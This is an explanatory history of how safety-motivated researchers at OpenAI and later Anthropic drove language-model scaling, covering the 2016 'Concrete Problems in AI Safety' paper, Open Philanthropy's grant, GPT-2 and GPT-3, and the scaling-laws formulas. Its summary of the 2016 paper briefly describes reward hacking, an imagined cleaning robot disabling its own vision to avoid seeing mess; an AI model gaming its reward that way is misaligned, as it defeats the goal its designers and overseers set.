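# Safety-motivated researchers who ended up driving AI scaling and capabilities

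## Safety research, capabilities research and the people in this history

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that AI systems may do. A small group of safety researchers has focused mainly on the risk of catastrophe from very capable systems. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Since about 2016, many people have done both kinds of research.

Anthropic is the clearest example. Seven people left the AI laboratory OpenAI around the start of 2021 to found it. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela introduced the team by its work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and on scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's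 error falls as the model grows. Dario said that everyone seemed to have a model like GPT-3 by then, and that all seven founders cared a lot about AI safety. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as now a public company worth $1 trillion and at odds with parts of the safety movement that helped create it.

People who feared very powerful AI did much of the work that brought it nearer, though not all of them entered the field because of that fear. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he joined in 2014 to speed up medical research and came to see the risks later. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the founders that Anthropic released in December 2024, Kaplan said that he had grown bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Another founder recalled wanting to help with AI safety in 2016 but not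 knowing how. Still, the worry came before Anthropic was founded, and Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes the same point about AI company leaders in general, many of whom gave their warnings before they worked in the industry.

### Language models and scale

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The network does a long series of calculations using adjustable numbers called parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. During training, a computer feeds the network some text, compares its prediction with the text that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over billions of words. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, which in practice depends on how many specialised chips run and for how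 long. Models pick up skills such as arithmetic and translation without separate training in them, because those skills help predict text in which people add or translate.

Scaling means adding parameters, data and compute while leaving the method largely unchanged. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dario Amodei said that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as it grows, by about the same amount with each doubling in size, but that particular skills can appear abruptly. A model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got 70 or 80 per cent of such sums right. Amodei valued this as a small, observable version of the sudden change that people feared from AI at human level, but it also gave anyone with the money a reason to buy more chips.

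### A small community with a plan

Around 2015 it was easy to tell safety research from capabilities research, because different people did them in different places. Capabilities researchers at universities, Google Brain (a research group inside Google) and DeepMind (a London laboratory that Google owned) ran experiments and tried to beat the previous best result. Safety researchers worked mostly outside these institutions, and on theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, around 2000, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings with drawing them into the field. The community gathered on LessWrong, a discussion site that, according to the Longterm Wiki, dates from 2009 and rests largely on those writings. The founder who wanted to help in 2016 recalled, in the Anthropic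 conversation, being advised to get extremely good at decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. Other advisers doubted that dramatic AI was coming. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe".

Money and recruits came largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. At first it focused mainly on causes such as malaria nets and deworming. AI catastrophe was a common topic at its 2015 San Francisco conference, but the journalist Dylan Matthews, who attended, did not take the idea seriously because it was weird. henryaj writes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Matthews has since lamented getting it wrong.

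The movement's main AI funder was Open Philanthropy, now renamed Coefficient Giving. A speaker for Open Philanthropy (2017) told a research event that its main task was helping Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give away their fortune, and that its giving had first reached a high level, over $100 million, in 2016. Transformer, which the same funder supports, puts its spending on "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. The field stayed tiny all the same. Some years after that event, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put it at about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. At OpenAI, about seven of some 400 staff worked on the team for scalable alignment. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend.)

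A group of that size had little hope of stopping everyone else, so it planned for differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities so that safety is further along when dangerous capabilities arrive. By this reasoning, a project that brings dangerous systems six months closer may still be worthwhile if it brings the means of controlling them a year closer. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* expresses the same idea in its goal to "differentially accelerate" safety work.

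Nobody can measure either of those numbers in advance, and critics inside the community saw that this could lead to biased judgements. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that most of the ways in which a piece of research might help alignment have not happened yet, so people can reach any verdict on it and will want the one that favours their own work. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, applies this criticism to the field's history in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that differential impact was a background consideration for MIRI and mattered far more once effective altruists began to justify research by its expected consequences. The plan does seem to have ruled out very little by itself. MIRI, worried about speeding up capabilities, stopped publishing most of its research by default, while others with the same worry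 built larger models.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published in June 2016, did more than any other paper to join safety to mainstream machine learning. It dealt with accidents, meaning cases where a designer has a task in mind and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford.

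They asked where in the design of a system things go wrong, and illustrated the answers with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean.
- *Reward hacking.* Its reward depends on finding no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* It should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but people cannot check every decision.
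- *Safe exploration.* It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- *Distributional shift.* It takes habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly specified goal. Oversight becomes a problem when the designer knows the goal but finds it impractical to check often whether the system is meeting it. Exploration and distributional shift can cause failures in learning even when the goal is right. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem, and contrasted this approach with MIRI's more philosophical work, which had not focused much on modern machine learning. They argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence.

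That made safety respectable, but it also made safety work overlap with capabilities research. Experiments of this sort need current systems and people who can build them. A robot that does not exploit flaws in its reward function is both safer and better at its task. The authors said that the better the field understood these problems, the more successful it would be in developing useful and important systems. Scalable oversight in particular leads towards reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer and which companies later used to make chatbots.

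In the Anthropic conversation, one founder called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* almost a political project and recalled talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. He thought its list of problems had not held up very well, but that the paper mattered as an exercise in building consensus. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treats the list as a commonly cited taxonomy, but looks for aspects of real accidents that the list misses.

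The paper's author list and acknowledgements include most of the people who recur in later disputes over safety and scaling. The career accounts below are based mainly on Ngo, Transformer and the paper.

| Person | Part in the 2016 paper | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Author | Google Brain; OpenAI from 2016; Anthropic from 2021 |
| Chris Olah | Author | Google Brain; OpenAI; Anthropic from 2021 |
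| Paul Christiano | Author | Berkeley; OpenAI; Alignment Research Center; US government by 2025 |
| John Schulman | Author | OpenAI from its founding in 2015 |
| Jared Kaplan | Thanked for discussion | University physics; OpenAI; Anthropic from 2021 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Thanked for discussion | OpenAI; DeepMind by 2020; UK AI Security Institute |
| Shane Legg | Thanked for detailed feedback | DeepMind, as co-founder |
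| Holden Karnofsky | Thanked for discussion | Open Philanthropy; OpenAI's board from 2017 |
| Jan Leike | None | DeepMind; OpenAI from 2021; later Anthropic |

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, nine months after the paper, the community's main funder, Open Philanthropy, made a similar move towards the laboratories. It recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, although it described most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing the state of the art.

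Open Philanthropy's reasoning depended less on the money than on a partnership with OpenAI. Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance jointly with another member. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, policy analysis and good basic research. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would fairly likely have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped that the partnership would lend safety work legitimacy and improve careers for people who wanted to do such research.

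Two organisations that worked only on risk received much less that year. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) lists a grant of $1,995,425 to the Oxford institute, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) lists $3.75 million over three years to MIRI, an eighth of what OpenAI received. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

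Soon afterwards, Hoffman objected in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI presented short-term capability work as a path to safe superintelligence, which drew attention and money away from groups working on the harder problem. A later answer to the question *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* offers the defence that OpenAI would have existed anyway. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had welcomed the funder's involvement but didn't depend on it. This defence is plausible as far as the money goes, since Open Philanthropy noted at the time that OpenAI had other significant sources of funding. But it leaves out the effect of the endorsement, which is much harder to estimate. A young researcher worried about AI could now see the field's largest funder treating a capabilities laboratory as a good place to work on the problem.

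### Judging a career

Once safety researchers worked on the same systems as everyone else, their job titles no longer showed whether they were doing safety or capabilities research. *Alignment and capabilities* argues that if alignment means that a system does what its user intends, then a chess program that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, adds that nobody can reliably foresee what a piece of research will lead to, and that researchers who disagree about the danger will disagree about which effects are good. He suggests sorting research by its character instead. Engineering for good average performance, with scaling as his central example, is at the capabilities end, and scientific study of how minds work, aimed at worst-case failures, is at the alignment end. RLHF falls between them.

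Whether a particular person belongs among the safety-motivated people who drove capabilities depends on four questions:

- Was concern about safety among the person's reasons for doing the work?
- Was the work central to progress in capabilities?
- What reason did the person give at the time?
- What would probably have happened otherwise?

Statements people made before they had the job and the money are the best evidence of motive, and documents from the time are more reliable than memories, which tend to become neater than the events were. The last and hardest of the four questions is about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the person not acted. henryaj concedes that all of it might have happened anyway, but doubts that anyone else was about to spend millions of dollars on training language models. In the comments on the first post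 in Ngo's series, one reader offered a more mundane explanation for the lopsided record, which was that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment.

Role drift is a gradual change in the effect of a person's work while its stated purpose stays the same. A researcher might join a lab to study whether models can follow human wishes, spend a year making a model good enough to study, and end up improving a product, while still describing all of it as safety work.

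A person can also change their mind about the risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. If someone with such views moved to capabilities work, the move would follow from what they now believed, and their values need not have changed.

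Others advance capabilities on purpose, betting that this will help safety. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic's founders were betting on "scaling plus safety". He compared large models to infrastructure that starts out blank and takes its direction from what people do with it. Amodei still argues that the risk depends heavily on who builds AI and how. People who make this bet know that their work advances capabilities, though they may be wrong about the consequences.

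In real careers these often overlap. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that people seldom decide to trade humanity's safety for a salary. Instead, their beliefs shift until the rewarding course looks harmless or even helpful, and being intelligent only helps them find better justifications. If so, a sincere change of mind or a well-argued bet can itself be a product of drift. Taken alone, though, this argument would discredit any profitable belief, including true ones. Checking whether someone stated the view before they benefited from it, and whether they said what would change their mind, is more useful than guessing whether they are sincere. Ngo similarly asks people to publish the beliefs behind their decisions and to say so openly when events prove them wrong.

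## GPT-2 and GPT-3: enlarging language models in order to study them

OpenAI's language models grew out of work that had little to do with safety. In 2017, OpenAI researcher Alec Radford trained a network to predict product reviews one character at a time. A speaker at Hot Chips (2024), a chip design conference, recounted that a single neuron in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, which hinted that a system could pick up useful knowledge just by predicting text. Radford's next model, GPT-1, appeared in June 2018. It had about 117 million parameters and used the transformer, a network design Google researchers had published a year earlier. GPT-1 learned to predict the text of some 7,000 books, but for each task it still needed fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. After fine-tuning, it beat the previous best systems on 9 of 12 tests, though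 hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

Dario Amodei was running safety research at OpenAI at the time. In 2017 one of his teams had begun training systems on human preferences, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Backflips involve very little of what humans value, so Amodei wanted to try the method on something that people could talk to. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences" (Hao, *Empire of AI*, 2025). GPT-1 was the right kind of system but was far too weak for this.

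Anthropic's founders remember it similarly. In the conversation that Anthropic released, one of them called RLHF (training on human preferences) "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models were not smart enough for it. Another gave a broader reason. People at the time feared an AI that would become powerful without understanding human values or even being able to communicate, and a model that had learned from human writing would at least have absorbed much unspoken human knowledge.

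"The whole reason" probably oversimplifies his motives. According to a third remark in the same conversation, the scaling work sat inside Amodei's safety team for a different reason, which was that forecasting AI trends would make people take safety seriously. Amodei also believed in scale before any of these models existed. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that somewhere between 2014 and 2017 he became convinced that larger models would manage a very wide range of cognitive tasks. His 2019 remark to Hao shows that he didn't invent the safety reason later. But he also expected bigger models to succeed, and nothing he did at OpenAI required him to separate that expectation from his wish to study them.

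### GPT-2

Radford and Amodei worked together. In Hao's account, Radford gathered a larger and more varied body of text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively larger models, ending with one of 1.5 billion parameters, about thirteen times the size of GPT-1. OpenAI announced it as GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for nine months because it feared misuse.

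| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | About 7,000 books | Strong results after fine-tuning for each task |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | Coherent passages, and some tasks without fine-tuning |
| GPT-3 | March 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion word fragments | Picking up a task from examples in the prompt |

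The last column matters most for the safety plan. A user could paste an article into GPT-2, add "TL;DR", the internet's abbreviation for a short summary, and get a summary back, because on the web a summary tends to follow those letters. The summaries were poor, but GPT-2 could respond to ordinary language without special training, which is roughly what someone needs to give a system feedback on its behaviour.

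GPT-2 also changed minds inside OpenAI. Hao writes that many staff had doubted that language was a promising route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Meanwhile, OpenAI's robotics team was spending heavily on a mechanical hand that kept breaking. Amodei came to think that enlarging language models might be the fastest path to AGI, though probably not sufficient. He had wanted a language model for experiments a year earlier, and he now saw the same model as a possible route to the dangerous technology itself.

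### The Gates demonstration and Microsoft's billion

OpenAI needed much more money to build a much larger model and was looking to Microsoft for it. The companies had worked together before, but not warmly. According to exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, examined by GeekWire, Microsoft declined in 2017 to supply the computing power for OpenAI's project to beat professionals at the video game Dota 2. Early in 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train neural networks.

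Hao reports that by early 2019 only Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, still opposed an investment. Neither the games nor the robot hand impressed him. He wanted a model that could digest books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him a somewhat larger version of GPT-2, and Hao writes that the demonstration swayed him just enough for the deal to go through.

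Gates has a smaller part in the court record. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Gates had been clear in "wanting us to just do our own", and that Nadella and Scott eventually drove the decision themselves. GeekWire reports that objection alongside an email Scott sent to Nadella and Gates in June 2019, two months after the demonstration. The two accounts could both be true if Gates merely stopped opposing the investment. Nadella also testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because its work on transformers and large language models looked more promising than the alternatives. So the GPT models helped secure the investment, whether or not they won over Gates.

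The documents also show what Microsoft wanted. In June 2019, Scott and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve $1 billion. As GeekWire reported from the trial, Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead with its own training infrastructure and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what its cloud service, Azure, needed to become. The companies announced the deal in July and spoke publicly of keeping safety at the centre. Microsoft, which was trying to catch up with Google, would fund the large model that OpenAI's safety researchers wanted to study.

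### Ten thousand chips at once

Microsoft was about to build OpenAI a supercomputer with ten thousand V100s, then Nvidia's most powerful AI chips. Amodei wanted to use all of them to train a single language model. Hao writes that researchers had previously considered a few dozen chips large-scale, and that doctoral students at MIT and Stanford felt lucky to have ten.

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion fragments, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. If a V100 performs 30 trillion useful operations a second, forty of them would need more than eight years to train GPT-3, while ten thousand would need about twelve days.

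Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that a big jump in model size would work, and others objected that enlarging the models step by step would be more measured, scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted on the jump, with the leadership's support, and OpenAI soon made him vice-president of research. According to GeekWire, Scott testified that the companies had built the supercomputer within six months of the deal and that OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. The training seems to have needed only part of the machine, since *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues, reports using part of a cluster that Microsoft had provided.

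The colleagues who wanted smaller steps had a good case on safety grounds. If researchers build larger models in order to study them, moderate steps give them time to examine each one, and a surprise at 15 billion parameters is easier to deal with than a surprise at 175 billion. The largest possible model was needed for a second purpose, which was to stay ahead of everyone else.

### What GPT-3 could do

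GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier language model that used every parameter for every prediction. Its main novelty was few-shot learning. If a user types "sea otter" and "peppermint", each followed by its French translation, and then "cheese", GPT-3 adds "fromage", the most likely continuation. It picks up the pattern from the examples in the text, without any change to its parameters or any stored instruction to translate. With GPT-1, a developer would have collected thousands of translated pairs and fine-tuned the network on them.

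Brown and colleagues tested this on dozens of tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 71 per cent correctly with no access to reference material. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86 per cent, compared with a previous best of 68. People who read news articles of about 200 words correctly judged whether GPT-3 had written them only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-3 did poorly on other tasks, and it did no better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

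Amodei was most struck by GPT-3's ability to write very simple Python programs. He told the venture capital firm a16z that some were unlike anything the model could have memorised, when the conventional wisdom was that such models couldn't reason at all. He took this to mean that his group could keep scaling and that the models would become very good at reasoning.

### Who did what

Brown and colleagues list who did what at the end of the paper. Amodei designed and led the research. Brown, Mann, Amodei and Nick Ryder ran the experiments that led up to the final training. Mann and Radford prepared the data, and Radford had been the first to show that few-shot learning happens in language models. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would bring further gains, using the formulas they were fitting at the time. The paper credits Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist,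 as an early advocate of scaling.

Safety was only one of the motives for the project, and safety researchers did only part of the work. According to Hao, OpenAI's leaders had quite different motives. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in large transformers, fellow co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the biggest bet available. Radford had been training networks on text before Amodei's team took an interest.

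Amodei's safety motive is well documented, and there is evidence of Brown's from before GPT-3, since he co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced RLHF. The evidence for Mann is from later. The introduction to an interview, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, describes him as one of the architects of GPT-3 and deeply concerned with AI safety, but by then he had co-founded a company known for that concern. Without these three people, the project would have lost its leader and its two first-named authors but kept Radford's method, Sutskever's conviction and Altman's ambition.

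Accounts differ on whether Paul Christiano supported scaling up GPT-2. In *The Infinity Machine*, his book on DeepMind, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes that Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and Christiano favoured the aggressive scaling that set off a race. Richard Ngo notes in *What just happened?* that Mallaby was referring to GPT-2, and that Christiano told Ngo he had not supported scaling it up. Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI and Irving supported it. Irving told Mallaby that the team struggled for a while to get language models to follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

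Christiano's earlier writing makes his denial more believable. He had argued that researchers could do useful alignment work without first finding out what powerful AI would look like, and Ngo points out that Amodei and Irving's case for scaling resembled the view Christiano was attacking. But when Ngo looked for criticism of OpenAI that Christiano published while working there, he found only an endorsement of the safety team that Amodei ran. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues thanked Irving and Christiano for early discussions of language-model scaling, which is consistent with either account. Whatever Christiano said in private, an outsider in 2019 would have seen a respected safety researcher working at the lab that was doing the scaling.

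### Why safety research might need stronger models

Amodei's reasoning, put together from what he told Hao and from what the founders later recalled, has five steps:

1. Very capable AI is coming, and will probably resemble today's neural networks.
2. Researchers have to try out methods of controlling it on working systems, because reasoning alone will not show which methods fail.
3. People express and argue about values in words, so the test system must handle language well.
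4. No existing model does, so safety researchers have to help build one.
5. What they learn will be worth more than the time they lose by bringing powerful AI closer.

The first step has held up better than many safety researchers expected in 2018. Hao complains that OpenAI treated AGI as inevitable while doing more than anyone to bring it about, but how far others would have gone anyway is a separate dispute. Amodei described the second step to her as practice. Nobody knew what AGI would look like or when it would arrive, so his team looked for systems that posed some of the same difficulties, hoping to be ready for "the bigger leagues". The third step is also sound, because it is hard to imagine using a simulated figure that does backflips to test whether a system understands a promise or an insult.

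The first problem is in the fourth step, which has no stopping point. OpenAI built GPT-2 because GPT-1 was too weak to study, and GPT-3 because GPT-2 couldn't follow instructions reliably. By this reasoning, a model's failures and its unexpected abilities, such as writing Python, are both reasons to build the next one. Researchers could have set a limit in advance by naming the experiment, the smallest model it required, and the result that would lead them to stop building larger ones. There is no known statement of this kind from the GPT-2 or GPT-3 period.

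A reasonable reply is that some abilities, such as three-digit addition in Amodei's example, appear only at scale and can't be studied in smaller models. If dangerous abilities behave the same way, researchers who use only small models won't be able to study them. This is a real advantage of large models, but it doesn't help with the fifth step, comparing the gains and losses, which nobody had a way to calculate.

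Amodei's second argument was about timing. He conceded that larger models could worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned of when it announced GPT-2. According to Hao, he told the company that the right response was to scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, and Altman agreed. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to lengthen OpenAI's lead over China. On this view, somebody would soon build such models, and a careful laboratory that built them first could use the time before its competitors caught up to make them safe.

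For that to work, the lead must be long enough to be useful, the laboratory must keep its methods from spreading, and the people in control must spend the time on safety even when they could make money from a release. As vice-president of research, Amodei could influence the size of the lead, but he did not have the last word on how OpenAI would use it.

### The safety research that followed

RLHF on language models began soon after GPT-2, as Amodei had planned, but the early experiments used models much smaller than GPT-3. OpenAI's first study, in 2019, used a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and its 2020 work on training models to write better summaries used models with up to 6.7 billion. GPT-2 and one or two moderate increases in size were enough for this research, which had been the stated reason for enlarging the models. OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 in InstructGPT, released in 2022,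 which was as much a better product as a safety experiment.

The more ambitious part of the plan was to build on human feedback to find ways of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI from 2021, knows of only two attempts there at more principled research on that problem, and neither went very far. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues examined misuse, energy consumption and bias. They found, for example, that for 83 per cent of 388 occupations the model was more likely to continue with a word for a man than with one for a woman. Those are real harms, but they are not the catastrophic risks that had drawn people like Amodei to AI safety.

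Some good research on large models came later and elsewhere. Ngo, who is harshly critical of most of this history, praises *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Anthropic researchers found that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers are right, a finding that required large models. He also praises Anthropic's early attempts to work out how transformers compute their outputs, some of which used toy networks with no more than two layers. GPT-3 had some influence even on the toy-network research, which aimed in part to explain how a model learns from examples in its prompt, an ability that GPT-3 had made famous.

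Sam Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems at Anthropic, makes a broader defence in the comments on *What just happened?*, arguing that language models were a safer route to powerful AI than the likely alternatives. They produce text that roughly narrates their reasoning, which people can monitor, and they can help with work that no automatic test can score, such as investigating how another model behaves. If he is right, steering the field towards language did considerable good. This supports Amodei's choice to build language models, but not the decision to make them a hundred times larger in one project, since a slower programme would have produced language models too.

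### How long the lead lasted

Even with its slow release, OpenAI was offering GPT-3 to customers about three months after it had the model. Hot Chips dates GPT-3 to March 2020. In May, Brown and colleagues published their paper, which gave the model's size, the make-up of its training data and the results for eight models of increasing size. In June, OpenAI opened a commercial service that let other companies send text to GPT-3 and receive its continuation. By September, according to GeekWire, Musk was responding to reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence.

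OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters on its own machines, so it could monitor how customers used the model and cut them off, which it could not have done if it had published the model. But OpenAI seems to have turned to the practical side of safety late. In the conversation that Anthropic released, a speaker recalls one founder asking colleagues, after they had finished GPT-3, whether they had heard of "trust and safety", the ordinary work of policing abuse of a product.

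Other laboratories responded at different speeds. Hao reports that Google researchers were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with a design Google had invented. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. At DeepMind, GPT-3 helped those who already wanted to build language models. Researchers at Facebook asked for similar resources, were refused, and gathered what computing they could. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their research without reorganising around them.

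By October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia had trained a model three times the size of GPT-3. Microsoft Research's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2021) described it as the world's largest and most powerful model of its kind. OpenAI's lead over the best-funded laboratories had lasted less than two years, which fits Amodei's later remark to the Future of Life Institute about how common such models had become. Hao's reporting suggests that executives at rival companies were slow, which weakens the claim that OpenAI had to hurry, but researchers at those companies had seen GPT-3 and were already asking for chips.

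Most of the people who had argued for using the lead to work on safety had left OpenAI. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that after GPT-2 and GPT-3 his group had believed, more strongly than most of their colleagues, that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end, and that models needed something in addition to scale. OpenAI had come to share the first belief. In February 2021, after the group had left, Altman emailed Microsoft about a further investment and said his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", according to GeekWire, which found the email among the exhibits.

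## The scaling laws paper

Amodei's group had measurements to support its belief that models would keep improving with more compute. In January 2020, between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which gives formulas for predicting a language model's error from its number of parameters, the amount of text it trains on and the compute used in training. Jared Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked with OpenAI, and Sam McCandlish was at OpenAI. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

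### Measuring error

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. To calculate the model's loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results over a long test text. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss for that token is 0.69; if it gave one tenth, the loss is 2.30.

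Perplexity expresses the same quantity more intuitively. It is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.30 means a perplexity of 10. On average, such a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures, but the loss can't reach zero because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

Kaplan and McCandlish's team trained many models and varied one thing at a time. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The team also varied the shape of the network, the length of the passages it processed, and the number of passages it processed before each update to its parameters.

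A network's shape hardly affected its loss. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which had 48 narrower layers. When the team tested the models on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, the loss fell with size in much the same way. So a laboratory could get a better model by making it bigger, without finding a cleverer arrangement of the same parts.

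### The three power laws

The loss followed a power law in each of the three resources, as long as the other two were not in short supply:

- *Parameters:* L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- *Text:* L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- *Compute:* L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. C is compute in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives a loss of about 2.3, or a perplexity of about 10. The large constants depend on how the researchers divide text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. The exponents are the main finding, because they determine how much the loss falls when N, D or C grows by a given factor.

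| Resource | Exponent | Cut in loss from doubling it | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% | Plenty of text, and training runs to the end |
| Text | 0.095 | 6% | 20% | A large model, and training stops once test loss stops falling |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% | The model is the best size for the budget |

These are steeply diminishing returns. Halving the loss through compute alone would take about a million times as much compute. But the improvement was very regular. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the top of their range.

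### Spending ten times the compute

A laboratory with ten times as much compute as before can build a larger model, train on more text, or do both. Under the paper's rule, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so the laboratory should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only about 1.9 times as much text. The loss then falls by 11 per cent.

It may seem odd to favour size when the exponent for text is the larger of the two. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, which links the rule to the development of large models such as GPT-3, points out this apparent contradiction. The explanation is that larger models learn more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues described the loss during training as the sum of two parts:

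L = (N₀ / N)^0.076 + (S₀ / S)^0.76

N₀ and S₀ are fitted constants, and S is the number of training steps, each of which adjusts all the parameters once. The first part is the error due to the model being too small, and the second is the error due to unfinished training. Ten times as many steps removes 83 per cent of the second part, while ten times as many parameters removes only 16 per cent of the first. As training continues, further steps therefore soon reduce the error very little, and what remains comes mostly from the model's size.

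Researchers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. The team advised training a much larger model and stopping early, when its loss was still about 10 per cent above its eventual level. A model trained this way had 2.7 times as many parameters as one trained to within 2 per cent of its eventual loss, but reached the same loss with 65 per cent less compute.

The rule also suited a company with many chips. Training steps must run one after another, but their number barely grows with compute (the exponent is only 0.03). Nearly all the extra compute goes into making each step bigger, and many chips can share the work of a step. If engineers can divide that work efficiently, a laboratory with ten times as many chips can train a better model in about the same time.

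### From a gamble to a budget request

Without a formula, Amodei's proposal for one giant model depended on judgement, and a failed attempt would have wasted an enormous amount of computing time. The power laws let researchers test the idea with far less compute by training a series of small models, fitting a line to the results and using it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it. If a run with a hundredth of the planned compute reached a loss of 2.0, the formula would predict a loss of about 1.6 for the full run.

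Researchers asking for money to train a large model could now state the cost and the expected result. Because the first part of a training run roughly predicts the rest, managers could also stop a run early if it drifted off the predicted curve. Large models were still expensive, but the expense was much easier to justify.
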